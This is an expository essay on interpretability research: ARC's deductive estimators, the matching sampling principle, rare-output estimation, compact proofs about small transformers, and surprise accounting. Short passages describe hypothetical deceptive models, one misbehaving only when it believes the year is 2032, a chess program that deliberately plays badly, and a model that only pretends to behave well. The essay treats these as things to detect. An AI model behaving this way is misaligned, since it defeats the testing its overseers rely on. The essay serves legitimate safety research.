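A deductive estimator needs a way to handle structure that nobody has pointed out, and it usually treats quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. For example, suppose the circuit is (x1 and x2) and (x2 and x3), with each input equally likely to be true or false. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so an estimator that treats them as independent gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because all three inputs have to be true. An explanation that includes the shared x2 corrects the error.

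Errors can be much larger for larger problems. Wu estimates the number of completed Sudoku grids, which have nine rows, nine columns and nine 3 × 3 boxes, each containing the digits 1 to 9 once. There are (9!)⁹ ways to fill the boxes correctly. Any given row or column then has a probability of 9!/504³, about 0.0028, of also containing each digit once. Treating all 18 rows and columns as independent gives an estimate of about 15,000 grids, whereas the true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

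Part of the error comes from counting redundant conditions. Three rows run through the same three boxes, and if two of them are correct, the third must be. The estimate counts all three rows when it should count only two, and does the same with columns. Removing the six redundant conditions raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁹, which is still more than 200 times too low, so there is more structure to find. The redundancy is an explanation in ARC's sense, meaning information about structure that moves a calculation towards the truth. The example also shows that an estimate can be entirely deductive and still be far from the truth.

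### Following a distribution through the layers

Covariance propagation applies this sort of reasoning to a neural network. It computes the mean of each activation and the covariance of each pair across all inputs, layer by layer, rather than following individual inputs. At every layer, it treats the activations as if they had a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with those means and covariances.

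Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, so their means are 0 and their variances are 1. A layer's weights A and offsets b change the means μ and the table of covariances Σ by exact rules:

new means = A·μ + b

new covariances = A·Σ·Aᵀ

Next comes the ReLU. If z is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

mean of ReLU(z) = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ)

where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t and Φ(t) is the area under it to the left of t. The covariances after a ReLU have no equally simple formula. Wu prefers to calculate them numerically for each pair of activations, and doesn't mind if that involves some sampling, since a problem with two variables is small enough to cover thoroughly.

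The outputs of a ReLU are no longer Gaussian, so the method replaces their distribution with the Gaussian that has the same means and covariances, then moves on to the next layer. Wu calls such methods deduction-projection estimators. They alternate between exact calculation (deduction) and replacing a complicated distribution with the nearest simple one (projection). Projection is a kind of fitting, but it fits the simple distribution to one calculated from the weights, and a formula gives the result.

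Take the one-unit network ReLU(x − 3), with x standard normal. Here μ = −3 and σ = 1, so

mean = −3·Φ(−3) + φ(−3) = −3 × 0.00135 + 0.00443 ≈ 0.00038

The output is positive only when x is above 3, which happens about once in 740 draws. If we take 100 samples, there is an 87% chance that all of them return zero, in which case we can't distinguish this network from one that always returns zero. If exactly one sample is positive, the estimated mean will typically be about seven times too high. The formula gives the right answer immediately, and it would work just as well for ReLU(x − 10), whose output is positive too rarely to detect with any practical number of samples.

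The formula is exact here because x is normal, but it can be wrong for a second layer. The network ReLU(−ReLU(x)) always returns 0, since the inner ReLU is never negative. Covariance propagation replaces the inner ReLU's output with a Gaussian that has the same mean, 0.399, and standard deviation, 0.584. That Gaussian is below zero about a quarter of the time, so the formula gives a mean output of 0.086. We can trace the error to the projection, which discards the information that a ReLU's output is never negative.

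Cumulant propagation improves on tracking only means and covariances at each layer by also tracking higher-order cumulants. These measure how three or more activations vary together beyond what their pairwise covariances imply. They are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they show how far the activations are from Gaussian.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC needed a standard for how good such estimates should be, and in 2025 it chose to measure them against random sampling. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator G with the following property. For every setting θ of the weights, there is an explanation π, no more than roughly as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

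- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
- the squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output;
- G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. With ε = 0.1, G may take as long as 100 runs of the network, and its squared error must be no larger than the expected squared error of the average of 100 samples.

The third condition makes the principle interesting, because without it sampling would satisfy the principle with no explanation at all. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, says that its researchers can now classify most methods as mechanistic or not with confidence, by asking whether the method found the reasons for a pattern or only assumed that some existed. They can't yet state this test precisely enough for an outsider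 to apply it.

The principle requires mechanistic estimates only to match sampling because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. In the circuit whose output depends on ten bits, the 49% was a chance result of 1,024 effectively random outputs, and an estimator with time for 512 runs can do only slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method that always does at least as well as sampling will do much better on trained networks, since they have plenty of structure. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately from about a million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the disaster directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Christiano now holds a stronger version of the conjecture, in which mechanistic estimates improve faster than the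 best empirical method on every problem as computing time increases.

There was a loophole in the first version of the principle. As the first section noted, π could simply state the network's average output, which G would then repeat. ARC's repair splits the network's input into a context c and the rest, x. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone draws c at random, and G must estimate the average output over x for that particular c. The condition on the error becomes

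average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M(c, x))² ≤ ε² · average over c of the variance over x

where M(c, x) is the network's output. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, and no explanation the size of a network can list the answers. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over c, because some contexts may be impossibly hard. The context could itself be a program that the network runs, and an explanation written beforehand can contain nothing about that program.

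The explanation could also store answers in the weights of a surrogate, fitted to predict the average output from c, and G could just run it. This might meet the limits on time and error at a generous tolerance, but it would fail as ε shrinks, because the permitted error falls towards zero while the surrogate's error stays the same. Requiring accuracy at every tolerance therefore excludes any imperfect surrogate in theory, but someone who tests a single tolerance would have to rely on the undefined word "mechanistic" to exclude it.

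### Training the explanation alongside the network

The principle is only that a good explanation exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, into a trained network. For every T there should be an explaining algorithm E that receives the same random choices and produces π in roughly the same amount of time. Intuitively, E follows the training and adds to the explanation as structure forms in the network. If E takes as long as T, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

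If gradient descent replaced E, as Christiano hopes, explanations would be fitted objects as large as the network, and perhaps just as unreadable. They would provide better estimates. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, he describes an explanation of a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. Nobody could read in it that the program isn't trying, but its estimate of the program's chance of winning a particular game would be lower when the program wasn't trying, because the explanation would have to include whatever mechanism made it lose.

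This plan fails the strict form of the first section's requirement because it involves fitting. Whether it meets the qualified form depends on what keeps a fitted explanation faithful to the target. One safeguard is that G takes the target's weights as input as well as π, so it could compute the correct output at (1, 0) in the first section's example. A surrogate has no such connection to the target after fitting.

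But π also specifies which parts of the calculation G can skip, and it could be wrong. For example, an explanation might include the false claim that x1 never matters. ARC doesn't make G verify such claims, whereas a proof checker verifies each line of a proof. Wu points out that a deductive estimator has no guarantee like a proof checker's, and that someone who chose the arguments carefully might be able to make it return any wrong answer they liked.

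ARC leaves out verification for two reasons. First, a proof of the "train and explain" version would already guarantee accuracy on average over training runs. Second, some true facts can't be verified briefly. Suppose the training algorithm tried a great many random networks and kept the one with the most unusual average output. E could report this because it has access to the training process, but there would be no short way to confirm it from the finished weights. ARC also considers a version with verification, but expects it to take longer by a factor equal to the number of weights, which would be impractical for a large network.

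The proposed safeguard is therefore a theorem about the whole procedure, which could tie the explanation to its target better than any number of test inputs could. Nobody has proved such a theorem for a network with fully trained weights. Until someone does, the obvious check is to compare G's estimates with those from heavy sampling, on questions not used to find π. A fitted explanation could fail that check, so the check is independent in the sense of the first section. But it works only where sampling works, and ARC most wants estimates for events too rare to sample. Trusting G's estimates for those events would mean trusting that G reasoned from structure, a property ARC can't yet define.

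### Results on random and trained networks

ARC's first success was on a geometric problem. Given k random directions, the task is to estimate the probability that another random direction lies within 90 degrees of all of them. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network with random weights returns all zeros. The method processes the directions one at a time, updating a polynomial that approximates the condition for the directions processed so far, and computes the probability from the final polynomial. ARC reports that the method is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice, and that a generalisation works for some other problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

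Hilton shows that the polynomial method's error on this problem falls slightly faster than sampling's as the budget grows. He cautions that one term of the polynomial is counted as equal to one sample in the graph, although a term takes more computation. The slopes of the lines are therefore better evidence than the gap between them.

The strongest result came in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with several layers and random weights. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not Gabriel Wu, who wrote the thesis.) The paper's program takes the weights of one network and uses cumulant propagation to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running any input through the network.

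This method suits wide random networks. If a layer has n units, the covariance between two different units is typically only about 1/√n, and leaving out the higher-order cumulants causes less error as n grows. Relations between a unit and itself do not shrink in this way, so the program calculates them more carefully. Tracking one more order of cumulants multiplies the computation by about n and divides the squared error by about n, just as taking n times as many samples would. The method's advantage over sampling comes from storing cumulants of the third order and above compactly, which reduces the computation by a factor of about n without changing the answer.

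Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their program needs only n/ε² when ε is small enough. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks, which they tested separately. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as they estimated rarer events.

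This is good evidence that deduction can beat sampling on a network far too complicated to follow by hand. It is much weaker evidence about explanations, because the program doesn't use any. Random weights contain no learned structure, so π is empty. As Hilton says, a trained model has a lot of structure, and a mechanistic method must find that structure before exploiting it.

ARC's first serious attempt at training used a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights learns. Ordinary cumulant propagation may fail here because trained weights can make the higher-order cumulants the important ones. The network is close to a polynomial in its inputs, so ARC uses the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation and believes an explaining algorithm could learn them during training. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from these coefficients.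 At the end of 2025, ARC could compute this sum by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for a faster method for other cases.

An explanation of this kind closely resembles a surrogate, since a polynomial fitted to enough of the network's outputs would have nearly the same coefficients. But the network is small enough that anyone can also calculate a coefficient from the weights and check the learned value against it. This check does not depend on which inputs appeared in the data, and the polynomial would need this kind of connection to the network to count as more than a good fit.

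Wu's thesis uses a deductive estimate of accuracy for a different purpose, as the training target for small networks on a toy task. A classifier's accuracy changes in jumps as its weights change, so gradient descent can't improve it directly and normally uses a smoother substitute. Wu's estimate often worked better than the standard substitute.

ARC uses AlgZoo, a collection of tiny models trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list, to test whether it can explain trained networks. In 2026, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

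### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Deducing behaviour from weights is useful in practice because some failures are too rare to find by testing. Hilton imagines a model that checks whether the year is 2032, behaves perfectly if it isn't, and does something terrible if it is. Testers could change the dates on the documents they show it, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies. A good estimator would need only a range of inputs that might include one that convinces the model it is 2032. For example, three units might each detect a different sign of the year 2032, with the bad behaviour occurring if all three are active. An estimator that found this structure could assign the behaviour some probability even if nobody could write a document that triggered it.

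Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested several methods on language models with one, two or four layers and up to roughly a million parameters. The inputs were random word-pieces, each drawn independently. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's top prediction was one particular word-piece, such as "tree". They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method about as much computing time as 100,000 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities, they ran the models a billion times.

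The methods that did best use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the event is more common, then corrects for the change. For example, to estimate how often a standard normal x exceeds 3, we could draw from a normal distribution centred on 3. About half the draws exceed 3, and each of those is weighted by the ratio of the old probability density to the new one, which is 0.011 at x = 3 and smaller beyond it. Averaged over all draws, with the rest counting as 0, these weights approach the correct probability of 0.00135, and 100 draws are enough for a decent estimate. For the language models, Hilton and Wu used gradients to work out which word-pieces made the chosen output more likely.

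The best method inspired by deduction came second. It runs the model on n samples and splits each list of final activations into two parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. A sorting trick keeps the amount of computation manageable. Ordinary sampling and a simple Gaussian fit did worst.

The deductive methods lost, but this was a weak test of deduction from the weights. The runner-up started from samples and looked only at the model's last hidden layer, and its only deductive element was the assumption of independence. The result does show that the sort of deduction researchers could apply to a trained transformer at the time was less useful than a clever search for inputs.

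Hilton points out that such searches can fail. A hash function is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the last 200 bits of its input's hash are all zero. With a good hash function, nobody knows a much better way to find such an input than trying inputs at random, which would take about 10⁶⁰ attempts, so importance sampling would not help. An estimator that read the weights and treated the hash's output as random would estimate the probability of misbehaviour as 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁶⁰. The argument is sound, but it concerns a case designed to defeat searching, and nobody has shown that a deductive method could find such a mechanism in a real trained model.

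### Whether anyone can find the explanations

ARC's plan depends on two beliefs, which Christiano sets out in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Mathematicians have a version of this called the no-coincidence principle, a name Christiano credits to Timothy Gowers. The principle doesn't cover facts that need no explanation. For example, Wu points out that the first 100,000 digits of π contain more odd digits than even ones, but the same would be true of a random sequence about half the time.

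David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had stopped believing in the plan. He doubts even this first belief. The potential counterexample that worries him most is the Hadamard conjecture, a simple statement about tables of 1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but neither he nor his colleagues could find a simple argument for it. ARC has to hold either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason it is true.

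Matolcsi's main objection is to the second belief, that finding explanations is feasible. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did. Nothing else inside the model explains this, so an explanation has to accept it as a brute fact. But if explanations may contain brute facts, one of them could be "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", which would make the explanation useless for finding a model that only pretends to behave well. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which brute facts to allow.

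Moving the line in the other direction also causes a problem. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that gets credit for deeper explanations might use all its compute deriving the theory of gravity, which the model never learned, and never reach the part of the network that matters. The same problem arises when a model uses a search engine, since explaining its success seems to require explaining the internet. Matolcsi expected ARC's work on small algorithmic tasks to avoid these questions because such tasks contain no facts about the world.

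Christiano answered him in 2026, after returning to ARC, and conceded that some of these worries had applied to the earlier plan. ARC was then willing to treat even some logical facts as brute, such as a queen being worth about nine pawns. It now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone. An estimator should be able to estimate how much losing the queen hurts a given chess program against a given opponent, more accurately than playing a comparable number of games would. Brute facts would come only from data whose source nobody can specify. The explanation would also leave out the endless unimportant details, which the estimator would compute when a question required them. Its estimates would get more accurate the longer it ran.

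Christiano proposes to distinguish the "Obama" case from the good-behaviour case by preferring simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's weights, but the fact that a certain model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts about the data would not select it.

This reply is clearer than the plan Matolcsi criticised. ARC would not have to decide which parts of a network deserve an explanation, because it would explain all the learned structure, which Christiano acknowledges is harder. The preference for simple facts is also untested. Christiano thinks ARC could test it quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, but the AlgZoo models are such a setting, and ARC can't explain those yet. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to argue the point.

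Matolcsi and Christiano disagree more about the odds of success than about the difficulty. Matolcsi put the chance that the full plan would work at about zero, and recalled that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. Christiano thinks the first belief is very likely to be true but gives the second a less than 50% chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for models trained on real-world data, and using those explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

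## Proofs and surprise accounting as measures of an explanation

A deductive estimate has no guarantee, so anyone who doubts it has to compare it with samples. But if an explanation helps to prove that a network is right on at least 95% of inputs, that bound is guaranteed, and nobody has to take the explanation on trust.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, show how to connect the two. (The first author is again Wilson Wu.) They write a program called a verifier, which takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a lower bound on accuracy. The verifier has to be sound, meaning that its bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever explanation it receives. Their verifier has four steps:

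1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, find the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above every wrong one.
3. Calculate from the weights how much the real network could differ from the idealised one.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

Suppose the idealised network gives the right answer 10 points and the best wrong answer 4, a margin of 6. If the real network's margin can be at most 5 points smaller, the right answer still wins. If it could be 7 points smaller, the input doesn't count towards the bound. When the explanation is wrong, the two networks' margins could differ by a lot, so the bound is weak or zero.

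A proof's guarantee holds only for the inputs it covers. Suppose the target computes 3·x1 and the explanation is 3·x2. If the proof covers only inputs with x1 = x2, it is easy to prove correctly that the two are equal, even though the explanation uses x2 instead of x1. This mistake affects the bound only if the proof also has to cover inputs where x1 and x2 differ, such as (1, 0).

Running the network on every input also proves its exact accuracy but explains nothing, so the length of the proof has to count as well. In episode *40* (2025) of AXRP, a podcast on AI research, the software-verification researcher Jason Gross describes a baseline. Running a perfect network on half the inputs proves that it is at least 50% accurate, so without any understanding the bound grows in proportion to the work. An explanation has to prove a higher bound with the same amount of work.

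Length here means the time it takes to check the proof, excluding the time spent finding it. Researchers can therefore use as much training as they like to look for an explanation, because the proof is an independent check on whatever they find. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers obtained it.

### Proofs about a small transformer

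Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of them from different random starts, each with a single attention layer and no MLP. Average accuracy was 99.92%.

The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the sequence 7, 7, 10, 7, the 10 gets about 41 times as much attention as each 7, or 93% of the total. In 9, 9, 10, 9, the 10 gets only 53%.

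The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this mechanism to different degrees. Brute force has to check 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. The "cubic" proof uses the fact that a network of this design is right on a sequence if it is right on all the simpler sequences that contain only the original's largest number, its last number and one other number from it. That leaves a small multiple of 64³ (about 262,000) cases. "Sub-cubic" proofs go further by treating all sufficiently small numbers together, since the network hardly attends to them.

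| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column is the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the structure used in the proof. For brute force, this is 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ values.

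The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. Making the proof another sixteen times shorter loses 25 more points.

The averaging trick shows how understanding a network can tighten a bound. Suppose one part of the network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is 0 or 10. The sum is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately adds 0 and −10, which gives a bound of −10. Someone who knows that the second part depends mostly on y can move that dependence into the first part before taking the worst case, and the bound becomes 0.

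Gross and colleagues also found a link between the tightness of the bounds and faithfulness. Some proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of the number attended to, a simplification that is closer to the truth for some of the 151 networks than for others. Where it was closer, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds, and in the clearest case this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. I'd expect some link in any case, because the proof subtracts an allowance for whatever the simplification leaves out.

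### Errors that might all point the same way

The bounds get worse as the proofs get shorter mainly because of what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A simplified account of a network leaves many small errors with no known pattern. Suppose there are 10,000, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, their sum is typically about 1 in size. A proof can't rely on the signs being random, so its bound has to allow for a sum of 100 in size, which occurs when all the signs match.

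Multiplying tables of weights makes this much worse. Gross and colleagues could simplify the finished attention table with little error. But when they simplified each of the tables multiplied together to make it, the worst-case allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the bound became trivial. The only fix they knew was to multiply out the full tables, which is the kind of work a short proof is meant to avoid.

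ARC funded this research but considers provable guarantees for large neural networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to deal with every way the parts of a network might interact, including accidental ones, and that proving the absence of structure is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, although the obvious guess is that it does. ARC therefore prefers deductive estimates. Its estimate for the same small transformers was much closer to their true accuracy than the proved bounds were, but it came without a guarantee.

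Gross is more hopeful. In the AXRP interview, he says he hasn't yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. He suggests training a network further until the noise that does nothing has shrunk, or replacing random arrangements with systematic ones. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, but confirming this means comparing every pair. Directions chosen by a rule could come with a bound on how far they are from perpendicular. These ideas might work, but both change the network, so the proof would be about the altered version.

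He also thinks the method is useful even if nobody proves anything about a very large model, since failed attempts show which parts researchers don't understand. So far, the non-linear steps seem to be the hardest to compress.

### Later proofs

Wu and colleagues used proofs to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams, which had given different explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of the same items into one. They trained 100 such networks on rearrangements of five items, which gives 120² = 14,400 possible inputs. One of the earlier explanations says that each unit responds in the same way to whole sets of rearrangements, but Wu and colleagues could not use it to prove a bound above 0% for any of the networks.

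Their own explanation adds a symmetry that makes every input equivalent for the idealised network, so the verifier needs to run that network only once. The verifier then bounds the difference between the idealised network and the real one. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time brute force took. It proved nothing for roughly half of the networks, and on inspection, many of these turned out to work differently from how the explanation describes.

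Interventions had not revealed the problem with the earlier explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated the published interventions on a network that could not work as the explanation described, the results still supported it. A tight bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of zero is weaker evidence against one, because whoever translates the explanation into a verifier may do it badly. The rejected explanation had described the individual units correctly.

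Yip, Agrawal and colleagues extended the method in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) to an MLP in a network that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. They found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one rectangle. They used this to prove, without trying all the inputs, that the approximation's error is at most 48–70% of the typical size of the correct value. The true error was 3–5%, so the bound was informative but very loose.

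By March 2025, Gross was trying to automate more of the work with crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the joined activations of all layers. The trained crosscoder implies a certain accuracy for the network. Turning this into a proof requires bounding how far the crosscoder's reconstruction of each input is from the original and how much that error could grow through the network. It also requires assuming that features combine only by addition and then bounding how wrong that assumption is.

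A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly produces some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing all the other components at constant values and running some sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit's outputs stay close to the full network's for every input within a small distance of the chosen images. To do this, they place the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input, and use an existing verification program to compare their outputs. Their search starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the program can prove that the remaining circuit still agrees with the full network.

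They compared 100 of these circuits on each image task with 100 that they had found by testing samples:

| Task | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampled / proved | Average time, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 s / 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 s / 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 s / 991 s |
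| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 180 s |

All of the proved circuits held, as the search guarantees. More interestingly, most of the sampled circuits failed after tiny changes to the images, and the proved circuits were only slightly larger.

A second guarantee, closer to an intervention, covers every combination of values that the omitted components could take on inputs from the region, so it shows that those components don't matter there. Circuits found by fixing the omitted components at zero or at their averages met this standard only 33–63% of the time.

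Even a circuit proved to match a network may not be the only one that does, as a toy example from Hadad and colleagues shows. A network with inputs x1 and x2 has six components and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The first component equals x2, the second and third equal x1, the fourth and fifth are each 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, and the sixth is always 0. The output is always x2. The first component alone reproduces it, but so do the second and fourth together, and neither circuit works if we remove anything from it. Both agree with the network on every input, so we can't use a proof of agreement to decide which one to call the mechanism.

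These networks are all tiny compared with current language models. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs still can't handle the largest models, and their guarantees cover only inputs close to particular images. Covering every input is far harder. Gross estimates that a brute-force proof for a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, instead of four, would take about as much computation as training GPT-4. For a language model, each extra word-piece of input multiplies the number of cases by the size of the vocabulary.

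### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's alternative, surprise accounting, doesn't require a proof. It asks how surprising a network's behaviour still is once we have the explanation, and adds a charge for the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

These two terms correspond to a proof's length and the looseness of its bound, but both are measured in bits, so we can add them. An outcome with probability p counts as −log₂ p bits, as in the message lengths used to score probes.

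ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves, each made of seven AND and OR gates with NOTs in front of some of the gates' inputs, and a final gate combines the halves. The circuit looks random, yet it returns TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
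| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOTs in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The ANDs and ORs are also swapped between the halves | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE output has one bit of surprise, the same as the result of a fair coin toss. An OR gate returns TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit for the explanation but reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, per input.

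The next step compares the NOTs in the two halves. At each of the eight original inputs, exactly one half has a NOT, and at the seven later pairs of connections, the halves match. Specifying these 15 coincidences takes 15 bits. They make the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125 and reduces the remaining surprise by just over 15 bits.

Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. This adds 7 bits to the explanation and completes it. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the second half computes the opposite of the first, and one of the two is always true.

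ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random, copying its negation and joining the halves with an OR. This involved exactly the 23 choices that the explanation has to account for, so there is no reason to expect an explanation with lower total surprise. For other systems, ARC suggests similarly comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour.

### The price of a second trained model

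Surprise accounting penalizes large surrogates because it counts the bits in their free parameters. Suppose a network sorts 10,000 inputs into two classes. If we treat each output as a coin toss, there are 10,000 bits to explain. A surrogate that matches every output using 1,000 fitted parameters of 16 bits each requires 16,000 bits, so it is worse than no explanation. A surrogate with 100 such parameters requires 1,600 bits. If it matches 90% of the outputs, about 4,690 bits of surprise remain, and the total of 6,290 is an improvement.

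But penalizing parameters isn't enough. For ARC's circuit, the surrogate "always return TRUE" has perfect fidelity and almost no parameters. It would score better than the 23-bit explanation while containing nothing about the circuit.

ARC describes the first term both as the number of free parameters and as the number of times the explanation works out for no apparent reason. Under the second, stricter description, this surrogate's total is 256 bits again. It gives us no reason to expect the circuit to agree with it, so their agreement is a new coincidence on each of the 256 inputs. The surrogate with 100 parameters also loses its advantage, since it summarises the network's outputs without explaining why these weights produce them.

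A surrogate derived from the weights has no fitted parameters, and its derivation explains why it agrees with the model. In the first section's example, a rule that prints the coefficients of any linear model returns 3·x1, so the agreement on every input follows from the rule.

The measure doesn't always favour elegant explanations. If a network has memorised a list of facts, a lookup table may have the lowest total, and ARC would accept it as the explanation. The ranking also depends on how many inputs we try. With only 50 of the circuit's inputs, "the final gate is an OR" would total 21.75 bits, slightly less than the complete explanation's 23. With 100 inputs, it totals 42.5 bits, while the complete explanation stays at 23 and also lets us work out the other 156 outputs.

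The bit counts are partly arbitrary. The final OR counts as 1 bit only because ARC assumes each gate is either an AND or an OR, with equal probability. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would count as 4 bits. The baseline is also a choice, and an explanation of a language model's predictions looks much better against random guessing over the whole vocabulary than against a guess based on how common each word is.

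One reply is that we can compare explanations of the same network if we fix the language and the baseline beforehand. Translating between two general-purpose languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, so large differences should survive a change of language if the behaviour is complicated enough. The gap between 256 and 23 is convincing, but a different language could easily reverse the order of 107.25 and 107.17.

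A more basic objection is that a good score doesn't mean anyone has learned anything. Gross and colleagues say their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights. Conversely, researchers had learned something true about the units from the explanation that earned 0% in the experiments on rearrangements. In defence of such measures, failed proofs were the only reason Wu and colleagues discovered that they didn't understand some of their networks.

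Gross and ARC also have a use for these scores that doesn't depend on human readers. Gross wants to give a powerful AI system a target that it can't satisfy by cheating. It is hard to know how far to trust such a system's English labels for a network's neurons, but anyone with a sound verifier can grade a proof it writes. When the compact-proofs paper appeared, ARC planned to search for explanations by gradient descent, using total surprise as the loss.

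## What counts as explaining a model

Two people can agree on every test result for a network and still disagree about whether anyone has explained it. One may want to know its working parts, while the other is satisfied once a person, or even a program, can predict what it will do. The disagreement is easiest to see when the prediction is perfect.

Suppose a network predicts how far a ball has fallen n tenths of a second after someone drops it, where n is a whole number from 0 to 10. The unit of distance is how far the ball falls in the first tenth of a second, about 5 centimetres. The network has ten hidden units. Unit k is 1 if n is at least k and 0 otherwise, and the output weights are, in order, the odd numbers from 1 to 19. When n is 4, the first four units are on, and the output is 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

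The formula n² gives the right output for all eleven inputs because the first n odd numbers add up to n². But the network adds the distances the ball falls in successive tenths of a second and never squares anything.

| Test | Network | Formula n² |
|---|---|---|
| n = 4 | 16 | 16 |
| n = 10 | 100 | 100 |
| n = 4, third unit switched off | 11 | 16 |
| n = 12 | 100 | 144 |

The formula has no part that corresponds to the third unit, so it still gives 16 when we switch that unit off. At n = 12, the network has run out of units. The formula still correctly predicts that a real ball would fall about 144 units of distance in that time if we ignore air resistance, but it no longer matches the network's output.

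### Parts and their organisation

On the mechanist view, n² does not explain this network. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study a complex network the way biologists study an organism, by working out which components matter, what each one does and how they work together. They think most current methods answer narrow questions for particular users, and that collecting such answers does not reveal how the whole network works.

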